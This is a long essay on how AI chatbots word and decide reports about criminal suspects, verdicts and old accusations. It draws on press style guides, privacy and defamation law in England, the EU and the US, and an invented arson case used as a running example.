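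A model can often replace nouns such as "accuser" or "alleged victim" with a description of what the person did. "The woman who reported him to the police" is longer, but it takes no position on whether she is right. All of these choices should follow a principle from Boyle and Jessie's *How to report sexual assault trials responsibly* (2021): presuming the accused innocent does not mean presuming that complainers (the Scottish term) and witnesses are lying. A model breaks this principle when it adds "unproven" to each sentence of the complainer's account but reports the accused's denial without comment.

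### After the verdict

American newspapers used to report that juries had found people "innocent", although juries return verdicts of "not guilty". *Not guilty versus innocent* (Brancaccio, 2010) explains that editors were afraid of accidentally dropping the "not" and reporting that an acquitted person was guilty. The AP Stylebook's rule then was to write "innocent". *Lost innocence*, in Columbia Journalism Review, cites the New York Times style manual's objection that defendants are presumed innocent and never have to prove it.

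AP has since changed its guidance. It now considers "not guilty" more precise and recommends "acquitted" when possible. "Acquitted" suits AI summaries well, because a model condensing a report can accidentally drop the "not" from "not guilty", just as a copy editor can.

A model can still use "innocent" to describe the legal status of someone who has been acquitted. If a user asks whether Marsh "got away with it", the model can reply that a jury acquitted him and that the law regards him as innocent, but it should not say the jury found that he did not do it. It also should not imply that the person who reported him lied, because an acquittal is not a finding that she did. It should avoid phrases such as "walked free" and "escaped conviction", which hint that the jury got it wrong. If it reports doubts about a verdict, it should name the person who holds them.

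After a conviction, the model can state the crime as fact. Continuing to write "alleged" misinforms the user and is unfair to the people Marsh harmed. If he still says he is innocent, the answer should state the conviction first and then his claim. If he has appealed, the answer should mention the appeal, and in countries where the presumption of innocence lasts until the judgment is final, it should explain that the conviction is not final yet.

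A guilty verdict does not prove everything the prosecution said. Suppose prosecutors told the jury that Marsh set the fire because of an unpaid debt. The jury could convict him of arson without deciding whether that was his motive. A model can then state as fact that a jury convicted Marsh of arson, but it should write "prosecutors said he wanted revenge over a debt" unless the judge made a finding on his motive.

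The guides have also moved away from labels for people with convictions. The older AP entries define a murderer as someone convicted of murder in court, and a felon as someone convicted of a felony. The 2024 chapter rules out "felon", "convict" and "ex-con" as nouns, and the Criminal Justice Alliance recommends "people with convictions". For a chatbot, the better argument for longer wording is that it carries more information. "A jury convicted Marsh of arson in 2026" gives the offence and the year, which "Marsh, an ex-con" leaves out. Some readers will still think the longer wording too gentle towards people who have done serious harm.

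### How wording affects readers

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about unfamiliar political candidates and asked for their impressions. Some headlines asserted something incriminating, such as a link to the Mafia, while others posed it as a question, denied it, or were neutral. The questions damaged the candidates almost as much as the assertions did. The denials did less harm but still left a worse impression than the neutral headlines.

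*Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) tested whether grammar affects blame. Participants read one of two accounts of the same accidental restaurant fire. In one, a diner knocked over a candle, and in the other, the candle fell over. Those who read the first account blamed her more and wanted her to pay more. This supports the guides that recommend choosing verbs carefully. It also complicates the advice to write every sentence in the active voice, because "Marsh set the fire" assigns blame even when "according to prosecutors" follows it. "Prosecutors charged Marsh" is also active, but it describes what the prosecutors did.

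Corrections reduce the effect of a false statement but do not remove it entirely. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Walter and Tukachinsky measured how much misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected. The average remaining effect was small (r = −0.05). Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. All three conditions apply when a person is acquitted a year after a dozen news stories about the arrest.

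None of this research compares "arrested for" with "arrested on suspicion of", or measures what readers take "alleged" to mean, so the guides' advice on those points is based on logic and experience. The headline study is also more than forty years old and was about politicians. Its results are still a good reason for a model to avoid headings such as "Did Daniel Marsh start the fire?" and to start with what is known. "Police have not named a suspect" is a better first sentence than "There is no proof that Marsh is the arsonist", though a user who asks about Marsh by name already has the accusation in mind.

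### One case from rumour to appeal

In this invented example, Ellen Price's house burns down in February 2025. She later tells police that she saw Marsh at her door with a petrol can, and he says he was at work. The acquittal, the dropped charge and the conviction below are alternative endings to the case. The overturned conviction is a later stage of the version in which Marsh is convicted.

| Legal stage | Sound sentence | Faulty sentence | What is wrong with it |
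|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | "I found no report that police suspect anyone of starting the fire." | "Marsh is allegedly behind the fire." | The only sources are anonymous posts, and "allegedly" makes them sound official. |
| Investigation | "Police said on 10 February 2025 that they believed someone had started the fire deliberately." | "Police have questioned Marsh, a suspect in the fire." | Police had spoken to him as a possible witness, as they had to other neighbours. |
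| Arrest | "Police arrested a man on suspicion of arson on 20 February 2025." | "Police arrested a man for burning down a house." | "For" turns the suspicion into a fact. |
| Charge | "Prosecutors charged Marsh with arson in March 2025. He denies it." | "Prosecutors have charged the arsonist, Daniel Marsh." | The label convicts him before the trial. |
| Trial | "Price told the jury that she saw Marsh with a petrol can. He testified that he was at work." | "The jury heard how Marsh carried a petrol can to the door." | "Heard how" presents one witness's evidence as fact and omits his. |
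| Acquittal | "A jury acquitted Marsh of arson in February 2026." | "A jury found that Price had invented her story." | The jury decided only that prosecutors had not proved the charge. |
| Charges dropped | "Prosecutors dropped the charge in November 2025 and gave no reason." | "Prosecutors admitted that Marsh was innocent." | They made no such statement, and "admitted" suggests that they had been hiding it. |
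| Conviction | "A jury convicted Marsh in February 2026 of setting fire to Price's house." | "Marsh is in prison over an alleged arson." | The court has found the arson proved. |
| Conviction overturned | "The Court of Appeal quashed Marsh's conviction in November 2026 and did not order a retrial." | "Marsh was convicted of arson in February 2026." | Every word is true, but the reader will think the conviction stands. |

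The first and last faulty sentences would be the hardest for an automatic check to catch, because the first, about the rumour, contains the approved hedge, and the last, about the overturned conviction, gives a correct date and offence.

Descriptions of Price need care at every stage too. Her house burned down, so she is the victim of a fire, not an "alleged victim". Once investigators have shown that the fire was deliberate, she is a victim of arson, whatever the jury decides about Marsh. If the Court of Appeal quashes his conviction because new evidence places him at work, she may have been honestly mistaken about the man she saw. A model could write that the new evidence contradicted her identification of Marsh, but it would need a separate source before suggesting that she lied.

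## Deciding whether to name a suspect or repeat a rumour

"Police arrested Daniel Marsh, 34, on suspicion of arson" would satisfy any style guide. But if the police release him a week later without charge, his employer, his landlord and anyone who searches for his name can still find out that he was once a suspect. Better wording cannot prevent that harm, because it comes from naming him. A model therefore has to make two separate decisions: whether to name a suspect and how to describe the case. Laws and newsrooms differ widely on when to name suspects.

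### Privacy before charge in England

English law protects a suspect's name most strongly before charge. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)* (2022). ZXC, whose name the courts have kept secret, is an American who worked for a company that operated overseas. A British law enforcement body was investigating him and his employer, and sent a foreign government a confidential letter asking for information. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published an article about the matters under investigation. The article was factually correct, as the law firm Weightmans points out in *He who must not be named…until charged*, so a libel claim would have been hard to win. ZXC sued instead for misuse of private information, which can succeed even if the published information is true.

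Courts decide such claims in two stages, asking first whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information and, if so, whether the publisher's freedom of expression outweighs it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that people under criminal investigation generally have this expectation until they are charged. At the second stage, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the trial judge had found "a very clear public interest" in keeping the letter's contents unpublished, and the Supreme Court left his decision in place.

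Bloomberg made four arguments against the general rule, and the court rejected them all. Bloomberg argued that news of an investigation does limited damage because the public can respect the presumption of innocence. The court replied that the presumption applies to criminal trials, but the question here was how other people, including those closest to the suspect, would react. Bloomberg also argued that libel law assumes ordinary readers can tell suspicion from guilt. The court answered that privacy law has a different purpose and protects people from true reports as well as false ones. The court also rejected the arguments that business dealings fall outside private life and that the subject of the investigation, alleged corruption abroad, had particular significance.

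Adding "he is presumed innocent" to each answer is worthwhile, but the court's view of how people react suggests that it would not make naming a suspect harmless. An employer who reads the reminder may still hire someone else.

The court's treatment of corruption is harder to accept. Part of a business reporter's job is to uncover suspected corruption, and an investigation can last for years without a charge. The rule leaves reporters some room, however. Crimeline's *Bloomberg LP (Appellant) v ZXC (Respondent)* records that Lord Justice Underhill, in the Court of Appeal, stressed that the rule was not universal and that particular circumstances could justify a different conclusion.

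Famous suspects have this protection too. In August 2014 South Yorkshire Police searched the singer Cliff Richard's home over an allegation of historic child sexual abuse, and the BBC broadcast the search almost live, with pictures from a helicopter. Police questioned Richard but never arrested or charged him, and in 2016 they told him that he was no longer under investigation. In *Sir Cliff Richard OBE v The British Broadcasting Corporation* (2018), Mr Justice Mann ruled that the BBC had infringed Richard's privacy. The Law Society Gazette's *Media and privacy* reports that the judge awarded £190,000 in general damages, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports a further £20,000 in aggravated damages. The police, who had disclosed the search to the BBC, had to contribute 35% of the general damages. More careful wording would not have protected Richard's privacy, because the search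 had taken place.

Once a suspect is charged, according to Weightmans, they can have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the matter. The College of Policing tells forces to name people when they are charged, unless reporting restrictions apply or there is an exceptional policing reason not to.

### Contempt and reporting restrictions

Contempt law protects the trial. In England and Wales, a publisher can be in contempt if it creates a substantial risk of seriously impeding or prejudicing active proceedings, and can face up to two years in prison. In its *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025), the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, accepts that a suspect's name, age, nationality or ethnicity is generally unlikely to create such a risk. It declines to call any category always safe, because immigration status, for example, could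 prejudice a trial for an immigration offence. In Marsh's case, a photograph might prejudice the trial if Ellen Price had not yet formally identified the man she saw, as might news of an earlier arson conviction that the judge had kept from the jury.

Publishers may not know when they risk contempt of court, because a criminal case currently becomes active on arrest but police keep arrests private (Tobitt, 2024, *Secret arrests could mean publishers don't know they are in contempt*). The Law Commission has recommended that cases become active on charge instead. A draft bill is due in spring 2027, according to the Commission's project page, *Contempt of court*. Even if Parliament passes it, privacy law will continue to protect suspects' identities before charge, according to the law firm Peters & Peters (2026).

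Withholding information can also do harm. In July 2024 an attacker murdered three young girls in Southport, and rioters injured hundreds of people in the disorder that followed. Some critics said contempt law had helped false stories spread by limiting what the authorities could disclose about the defendant. The College of Policing now lets forces consider releasing a suspect's nationality or ethnicity on arrest in high-profile cases where misinformation is raising tension.

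It is unclear how far contempt law applies to chatbots. The Contempt of Court Act 1981 covers communications addressed to the public or a section of it. An AI Overview shown to everyone who searches for a defendant seems to fit that better than a private answer to one user. The danger to a trial is clearest when the user is a juror, since English law forbids jurors to research their case. A model should decline to tell a juror about the defendant and suggest that the juror take any questions to the judge.

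Courts can also ban the publication of particular facts, and a model may never have access to the order. Initials in place of a name, as with ZXC, may mean that a court has restricted identifying the person. The restrictions in ZXC's case remain in force, so a model should not speculate about who he is.

### Children and complainants

In England, people who report sexual offences have a legal right to lifelong anonymity from the moment they make the allegation. The press has its own rules in the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025), which IPSO enforces. Under this code, journalists reporting a sexual offence against a child may identify the adult but not the child, and must leave out anything that implies how the accused and the child are related. IPSO's *Guidance on Reporting Sexual Offences* (2020) points to the extra protections in such family cases.

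When journalists name a man accused of a crime against a child, they leave out his relationship to the child, because two reports that are harmless separately can identify the child together. If one article names the man and another describes the victim as his stepdaughter, anyone who knows the family can work out who she is. This is called jigsaw identification, and chatbots are especially prone to it because they routinely combine articles. A model that names the man should leave out the relationship, even if an article it found includes it.

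In 2018 the publishers' association PPA explained that newspapers could legally name a child after arrest, because anonymity began only with the first court appearance. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *Code Review* records that the press decided to give children more protection than the law required, and editors now generally avoid naming under-18s before that first appearance. They may still name a child whose name is already in the public domain. A chatbot should not adopt that exception, since a classmate's post is enough to put almost any name online.

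### Lawfully obtained truth in the United States

American publishers have much more freedom. In 1978 two West Virginia newspapers named a 14-year-old boy accused of shooting a schoolmate, after reporters learned his name from people at the scene. State law made it a crime to publish the name without a court's permission. In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, holding that a state may not punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance unless it needs to protect an interest of the highest order. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Court applied the same reasoning to protect a newspaper that had printed a sexual assault victim's full name from a police report.

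Bloomberg would probably have won ZXC's case in an American court. But the constitutional protection covers only true statements, so it would not help a developer whose chatbot named the wrong man. These rulings also do not settle what a publisher ought to do. Many American newsrooms withhold the names of sexual assault victims even though the law allows them to publish those names.

A developer with users in the United States and Britain could try to apply each user's local law, but a user in Ohio may ask about a suspect in Leeds. It would be simpler for the model to avoid naming private individuals before they are charged, with exceptions for public officials, official appeals and names that established newsrooms have already published in serious cases. The model would then sometimes withhold information that an American newspaper could print, but this would rarely keep an American user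 from learning about a serious crime, since newspapers there usually name the suspect.

### How newsrooms decide

Nieman Lab's *Tell-all crime reporting is a peculiarly American practice* (2021) describes two media ethics scholars' interviews with nearly 200 reporters and experts in ten countries. Journalists in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden usually withhold the full names of suspects and even of people convicted of serious crimes, often printing a first name and an initial. They want to preserve the presumption of innocence, give offenders a second chance and spare their families. An editor at the Dutch news agency ANP asked, "What if he had children? They did nothing wrong."

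British editors have more freedom to name an adult suspect, although their code protects privacy. The code also discourages them from identifying a suspect's relatives or friends without consent unless those people are genuinely relevant to the story. A model asked about Marsh should therefore leave out his wife and children, even if a local paper has printed their names.

Under section 8 of the German Press Council's *German Press Code* (2017), journalists may identify a suspect only if the public's legitimate interest outweighs the interests of the people involved. They consider how strong the suspicion is, how serious the allegation is and what stage the case has reached, as well as the suspect's fame, earlier behaviour and efforts to get publicity. The balance generally favours naming the suspect if the crime is exceptionally serious, the accusation conflicts with the person's office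 or public role, or the authorities have applied for an arrest warrant. The code gives more protection to people whose convictions are in the past.

European human rights law limits how far German courts can restrict reporting on suspects. The publisher Axel Springer complained to the European Court of Human Rights about an injunction against reporting a well-known actor's arrest and conviction for a drug offence. In 2012 the court found that the injunction violated the publisher's freedom of expression.

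American reporters give a different reason for publishing names. Most of those interviewed regretted the harm, but they saw their first duty as watching the police and the government, and believed that police should never have the power to make undisclosed arrests. The Associated Press has departed only slightly from the practice of naming suspects. Under the policy Daniszewski announced in 2021, it leaves suspects' names out of brief stories about minor crimes when it does not expect to cover the case further, and it does not link those stories to articles that name the suspect. It still names suspects in significant crimes such as murder, partly for public safety, and the policy does not cover searches for fugitives.

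AP's reasoning applies well to chatbots. A user who asks in March about a shoplifting arrest will not hear from the chatbot when prosecutors drop the charge in November. The chatbot can search again if someone asks later, but the first user may never ask again. AP also reasons that such names seldom interest anyone outside the suspect's community, but this is less persuasive for chatbots because the person asking may well live nearby.

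Withholding names or accusations can protect powerful people. According to Nieman Lab, Dutch reporters and others often ignore accusations of domestic violence or sexual harassment against celebrities and politicians because they consider them private matters. Someone else harassed by the same politician may then believe she is the only one and never come forward. Waiting until a suspect is charged does not solve this if prosecutors need a second complainant to bring charges. English police can name a suspect earlier to prevent or detect crime, but that leaves the decision to the police, who may themselves be at fault.

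For a chatbot, the German factors are a better guide than a rule based only on whether the suspect has been charged, because they include the suspect's power and the seriousness of the accusation. A model will often struggle to judge how strong the suspicion is, since it sees reports and not the evidence. It can more easily judge whether the person holds public office and whether a newsroom has investigated the claim. A serious accusation of sexual violence should not count as private merely because the alleged act took place at home.

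### When repeating a rumour counts as making it

Repeating a defamatory accusation generally counts as making it, so an English newspaper that prints "neighbours say Marsh set the fire" must defend itself by proving that he set it, not just that the neighbours said so. If the article as a whole means only that there are reasonable grounds to suspect him, the newspaper must prove facts that supply those grounds, usually facts about his conduct. The number of neighbours who suspect him makes no difference. Without this rule, anyone could safely spread a false accusation by attributing it to someone else.

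The German Press Council requires journalists to present rumours as rumours, but in an English court that label is no defence by itself.

The law does protect some repetition. Fair reports of court hearings are privileged, and section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects statements on matters of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing them was in the public interest. Judges usually expect some checking, such as asking the accused person to respond. But they must disregard a failure to verify the accusation if the publisher gave an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the person suing. Lawyers call this reportage. It suits a quarrel between two councillors who accuse each other of fraud, where the news is that they are making the accusations.

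An American federal appeals court recognised a similar defence in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). It covered accurate, neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. Other American courts have rejected it, so a developer cannot count on it everywhere.

Developers may also struggle to use the English defence. It depends on what the publisher believed about a statement, and normally nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A court might accept that the developer reasonably believed in the rules that produced the answer, provided the model followed them. Until a court rules on that, neutral wording is a sensible precaution, but developers can't rely on it to protect them from liability.

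### Four requests

A few days after the fire, a user writes that everyone on her street thinks Marsh did it, and asks whether that is true. She already has his name, so the model has no reason to avoid it, but its answer could lend support to the rumour. The model could reply that it found no report that police suspect anyone, that it has no basis for the claim, and that anyone who saw something should tell the police. It should not search for Marsh's debts or old arrests, because almost anyone's past contains something that looks suspicious once people believe they set a fire.

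A charge or an official warning about Marsh would change the answer. The user's purpose matters too. If she wants help writing a post about him for the street's group chat, the model should decline to spread the rumour and offer to help her write to the police. But if she saw Marsh at the door with a petrol can, she is a witness, and the model can help her write down what she saw and when without first asking her to prove it.

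Another user asks what Tessa Lowe did. Lowe is an invented online cook with 80,000 followers, whose former assistant has posted that she hit him. Two gossip sites have copied the post, but he is still the only source. The model could reply that it found an accusation on social media but no independent reporting that supports it, and leave out the details of the accusation. If the user pastes in the post and asks for a summary, the model can summarise it as the former assistant's account without adding anything from elsewhere.

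The model could give more detail if an established newsroom had interviewed the assistant and asked Lowe to respond, even if the assistant never went to the police. It should then report both accounts and not treat the lack of a police complaint as evidence that he is lying. A public reply from Lowe would also justify more detail, because the Editors' Code of Practice Committee considers people's own disclosures when judging their privacy. A connection with her work matters too, because an accusation that she hit an employee is more relevant to the public than one about a quarrel with her sister.

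A third user asks about a national newspaper's report that an anti-corruption agency is investigating the transport minister over payments from a contractor. The model should name the minister, attribute the report to the newspaper, include any response, and explain that an investigation is not a charge. Journalists in all ten countries in the interview study agreed that the public needs to know when politicians are accused of crimes connected with their official duties. The agency's refusal to comment would not undermine the report. English police, for instance, have instructions to "neither confirm nor deny" a name that a journalist puts to them.

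The model should still take some care because of English privacy law. If the newspaper relied on a leaked confidential letter, a court would count that against publication, as it did in ZXC's case. A minister's use of public money is a stronger reason to publish than a private executive's business dealings, but it does not justify repeating every detail of the letter. The model should be more cautious if the only source is an anonymous post or a political rival. If the newspaper wrote only that "a serving minister" is under investigation, the model should not guess which one.

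The last user pastes in a story about the arrest of "a 34-year-old man from the town" on suspicion of arson and asks who he is. A model with search might find a post about police cars outside Marsh's house and a running club's page that gives his age. Both are public, but combining them would reveal a name that the police have withheld. The College of Policing tells forces to release fewer details when the usual ones would confirm someone's identity, and a model should not undo that protection by piecing the name together. It could answer that police have not named the man and that forces in England normally name suspects when they are charged. A general privacy rule, such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, would probably support the same answer.

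The user may then try names one at a time. If the model rules out the wrong ones and declines to comment on Marsh, its refusal identifies him. The model should give the same answer for every name, unless the police or a reliable newsroom has publicly cleared someone. It should then say that the person was cleared, because this protects someone innocent.

Asking a model to remove a mask from a photograph is worse, because AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details". Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at Berkeley, told NPR this after Renee Good's death.

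After the Minnesota Star Tribune named Jonathan Ross as the officer who shot Renee Good, the Department of Homeland Security would not confirm his name and demanded that the newspaper delete its story, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*. A model could still name Ross and cite the Star Tribune, since the public has a strong interest in knowing which government officer killed someone. In the arson case, the model should wait for a charge, a police appeal or comparable reporting with a good reason to name the man. If the suspect turns out to be 15, or the user wants to identify the complainant in a sexual offence case, the model should not give the name even if it finds it online.

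## Handling old accusations, acquittals and requests for erasure

A chatbot may be right to name Daniel Marsh when prosecutors charge him over a fire, but wrong to bring up the fire ten years later. If a jury acquitted him in 2026 and a landlord asks a chatbot about him in 2036, the landlord may let the flat to someone else even if the chatbot reports the verdict correctly. The choice is harder if the jury convicted Marsh and he has served his sentence, because he did commit the crime and some people have good reason to know about it.

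European courts have dealt with this problem for more than a decade in disputes about search engines and newspaper archives. Their main rulings predate AI answers about named people or do not cover them, but many of the tests still fit.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and Britain kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. The GDPR places duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data.

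Article 5(1)(d) requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Whether data is accurate depends on the purpose it is used for. An archived news report that police arrested Marsh on 20 February 2025 remains accurate as a record of that day, but a tenant-screening file that still listed him as an arson suspect in 2036 would be out of date.

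Article 10 allows a controller to use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or under a law that authorises the use and provides safeguards. Only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of convictions. In *GC v Google* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that these restrictions cover information about an investigation or trial even if the proceedings never showed that the person committed the offence. News of Marsh's acquittal would therefore count as criminal offence data.

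Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. This suits someone like Marsh, whose arrest was reported accurately but without the verdict. Article 17 gives a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. It applies only if at least one of six grounds is met, for example that the controller no longer needs the data or never had a lawful basis for using it. It also has five exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. EU countries must make separate allowances for journalism, so Article 17 does not let people delete news stories merely because they dislike them.

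### When a search engine must remove a link

*Google Spain* (2014), the case that made the right to be forgotten famous, concerned debt rather than crime. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed notices that Mario Costeja González's property was being auctioned over his social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The CJEU held that Google was a controller, with duties separate from the newspaper's. Search results for someone's name give users a "structured overview" from which they can build a profile of that person. The court added that processing even accurate data can become unlawful once the data is no longer relevant. As a general rule, the person's rights outweigh internet users' interest in the information, but the balance can shift if the person has a role in public life.

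The remedy is delisting. This removes a link from the search results for a person's name but leaves the page online, according to the board of Europe's data protection regulators (EDPB, 2026). Someone researching Spanish property auctions from 1998 could still find the notices.

*GC v Google* applied these principles to criminal cases. Google had refused delisting requests from four people in France. Investigators had questioned one of them, BH, along with other businessmen and politicians, in an inquiry into a political party's funding that began in 1995. He was discharged in 2010, but most of the links he wanted removed led to articles from the start of the inquiry, so they didn't report the outcome. Another of the four, ED, had received a seven-year sentence for sexually assaulting children.

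The CJEU did not decide whether either man should succeed. It told search engines what to weigh when a page describes an earlier stage of a case:

- the nature and seriousness of the offence
- how the case progressed and ended
- how much time has passed
- whether the person has a public role, and how they have behaved in the past
- how much interest the public still has in the case when the person asks
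- what the page contains, how it presents the case, and how it affects the person

The court also held that, even if the old links can stay, the search engine must order its results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with pages about the outcome at the top. It must do this no later than when the person makes a request.

A model can follow this rule more easily than a search engine can, because it writes the answer itself. "A jury acquitted Marsh of arson in February 2026" should come before any account of his arrest. If the verdict comes in the fourth paragraph, the answer is up to date, but many users won't read that far. A developer also has no good reason to wait for Marsh to complain before adopting the rule.

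### Proving that a page is wrong

TU and RE, two managers of a group of investment companies, asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's business model, saying the articles were inaccurate. Google replied that it did not know whether they were. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), explains who has to prove what.

The person making the request must show that the information, or a part of it that is more than minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they do not need to win a case against the website first. If the evidence is good enough, the search engine must delist the page. It may refuse if the inaccuracy is not obvious, and the person can then go to a regulator or a court. The search engine does not have to look for evidence itself, but once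 someone tells it of legal proceedings about the accuracy of a page, it must warn users about them.

Under this test, Marsh would have an easy case if he sent a court record of his acquittal to correct a page that called him a convicted arsonist. His case would be much weaker if he sent only his own statement that Ellen Price had lied.

The rule that Google need not investigate makes sense for a search engine, which did not write the page and may know nothing about its subject. It is less convincing for a developer whose model wrote the accusation, because Marsh would find it harder to prove that no source exists than to produce a verdict.

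The judgment also covered photographs of the managers, which Google displayed as thumbnails without the articles they had illustrated. The court required a separate balancing exercise for the photographs because they appeared outside their original context. A model similarly removes context when it takes one sentence about an arrest from a long article and leaves out the suspect's explanation.

Developers also need people to read requests for erasure. A standard reply is particularly unhelpful to someone complaining that a model made up a crime. In October 2026, Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reported that the court had found Google's standardised, automated replies inadequate under the GDPR.

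### Convictions that are true but old

Accuracy rules do not help people who committed the offence. In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), Mr Justice Warby ruled in the High Court on claims by two businessmen who wanted Google to delist reports of their convictions.

NT1 had received four years in prison for conspiracy to account falsely. He was still in business and did not accept his guilt, and the judge found that he had misled both the public and the court. He lost because people who might deal with him could still use the reports as a warning. NT2 had received six months for conspiracy to carry out surveillance. He had pleaded guilty, shown genuine remorse and moved to a quite different field. The judge saw no evidence that he would reoffend and ordered Google to delist the reports. One newspaper item had also falsely suggested that NT2 made money from his crime.

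The weight the judge gave to remorse is troubling as a general rule, because someone who was wrongly convicted cannot honestly express it. Victor Nealon protested his innocence for years before an appeal court quashed his conviction. A judge can at least hear a claimant give evidence, as Warby did, but a model would have to infer remorse from news reports, so it should leave it out. A model can more reliably check the offence, the date and whether the person's present work is related to the crime.

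The passage of time can matter even in a murder case. In 1981 a man shot two people dead on a yacht, and a German court sentenced him to life imprisonment the next year. The magazine Der Spiegel put three articles about the case online in 1999, and after he left prison in 2002 they appeared near the top of the search results for his name. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Domestic fundamental rights remain the primary standard of review* (2019) reports that the court, Germany's highest, ruled in his favour that year. It held that the lower court should have considered whether the magazine could limit what searches for his name retrieved while leaving the articles otherwise accessible.

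The judges also rejected the idea that people can decide for themselves what others remember about them. A publisher may put lawful old articles online and must consider protective measures only after the person explains why they are needed. DW's *German court upholds murderer's right to be forgotten* reports that lawyers and press freedom advocates welcomed the decision for different reasons.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) went further and accepted a change to an article. In 1994 the newspaper Le Soir named a doctor who had caused a crash while under the influence of alcohol, killing two people and injuring three. He received a suspended sentence in 2000 and obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. Two years later, the newspaper put its archive online, and the report became the first Google result for his name. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace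 his name with the letter X.

The publisher argued that this violated freedom of expression, and lost by 12 votes to 5. The majority thought the article could create a "virtual criminal record" for a man who was not well known, about events with no current or historical importance. An unaltered copy could remain in an archive that the public could not search. But the court stressed that press archives should normally stay complete and authentic, and that a publisher and a search engine may have different obligations to a person. A publisher's own journalism is central to press freedom, while a search engine mainly helps users find existing information about someone and build a profile.

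A chatbot is closer to the search engine than to the newspaper archives. Der Spiegel and Le Soir had recorded events that future historians might study, and removing a name damages that record. A model can leave the doctor's conviction out of an answer about his medical practice without changing Le Soir's archive.

### Spent convictions and American law

Some countries set a date after which most people can stop disclosing a conviction. In England and Wales, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 makes many convictions "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. If a court gave Marsh three years for arson in February 2026, his sentence would end in February 2029 and the conviction would become spent four years later, in February 2033, if he did not reoffend. He could then usually leave it off a job application, though some jobs, such as work with children, have stricter rules.

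People can still report a conviction after it is spent. For most purposes the law treats the person as if he had never been convicted, but as the High Court noted, he can sue for defamation over a report of the conviction only if he proves malice. Warby treated whether a conviction was spent as one factor among several, and a model should do the same. It should not try to calculate exactly when a conviction became spent, because it will rarely know the full sentence or whether the person has offended again, but it can recognise that a conviction that led to a short sentence twenty years ago is probably spent.

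American law gives people much less protection against true reports. Police in Connecticut arrested Lorraine Martin in 2010, and local news organisations reported that she faced drug charges. Prosecutors dropped the case, and under a state law she then counted as never having been arrested. She sued the publishers for keeping their stories online. In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled against her because the state law could not make accurate reports of her arrest false.

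The United States does restrict some users of old records. A federal statute generally bars background-check companies from reporting arrests more than seven years old but lets them report convictions of any age. Some American newspapers also review requests to remove names from old stories about minor crimes. An American developer could therefore adopt a rule close to the European one without treating it as a legal duty.

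### When there is no link to remove

Delisting works because a search engine keeps an index and can remove the link between a name and a page. A model that answers from its training data has no such index. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says in its privacy policy that models "do not store text like a database". The company offers to make a reasonable effort to correct false statements about someone, but warns that this may not always be technically possible.

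Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model itself contains personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it does not, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs. Later that year, the EU-wide board of regulators decided that the answer depends on the model, particularly how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. Both positions allow a person to complain about a false answer, but they differ on whether the developer might also have to change the model.

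The problem remains when a model can search the web. Suppose Google has delisted an article about Marsh's trial from searches for his name. A user asks a model about Marsh, and the model knows his home town and searches for arson trials there. It may find the article and restore the connection that Google removed. A model should therefore not search for criminal cases when a user asks a general question about a private person.

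A model can also go further than a search engine in building a profile of someone. In its ruling on AI Overviews, the Munich court found that Google's summary had a thematic structure that none of its sources had, according to PPC Land. An answer about Marsh could combine the acquittal, a speeding fine and a quarrel at his running club under the heading "Legal troubles". Even if every item had a source, the answer would present him as a man with a history of trouble, which none of the sources had done.

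It is unclear how strictly Article 10 applies to these answers. The CJEU let search engines consider the restrictions on criminal data only when someone makes a request, because of the search engines' "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer could ask for the same treatment, since nobody can check in advance every sentence a chatbot might produce. But a chatbot writes out the accusation itself, while a search engine only links to a page. The fairest solution would be to let chatbots discuss criminal cases without prior permission but hold developers to a higher standard of accuracy than search engines. If permission were required, a chatbot might be unable to tell a European user that a court convicted Lucy Letby of murder.

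### The Holmen complaint

The case most likely to test these questions concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and that nobody knows how ChatGPT produced it. The correct details made the false story easier to believe. Holmen says in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

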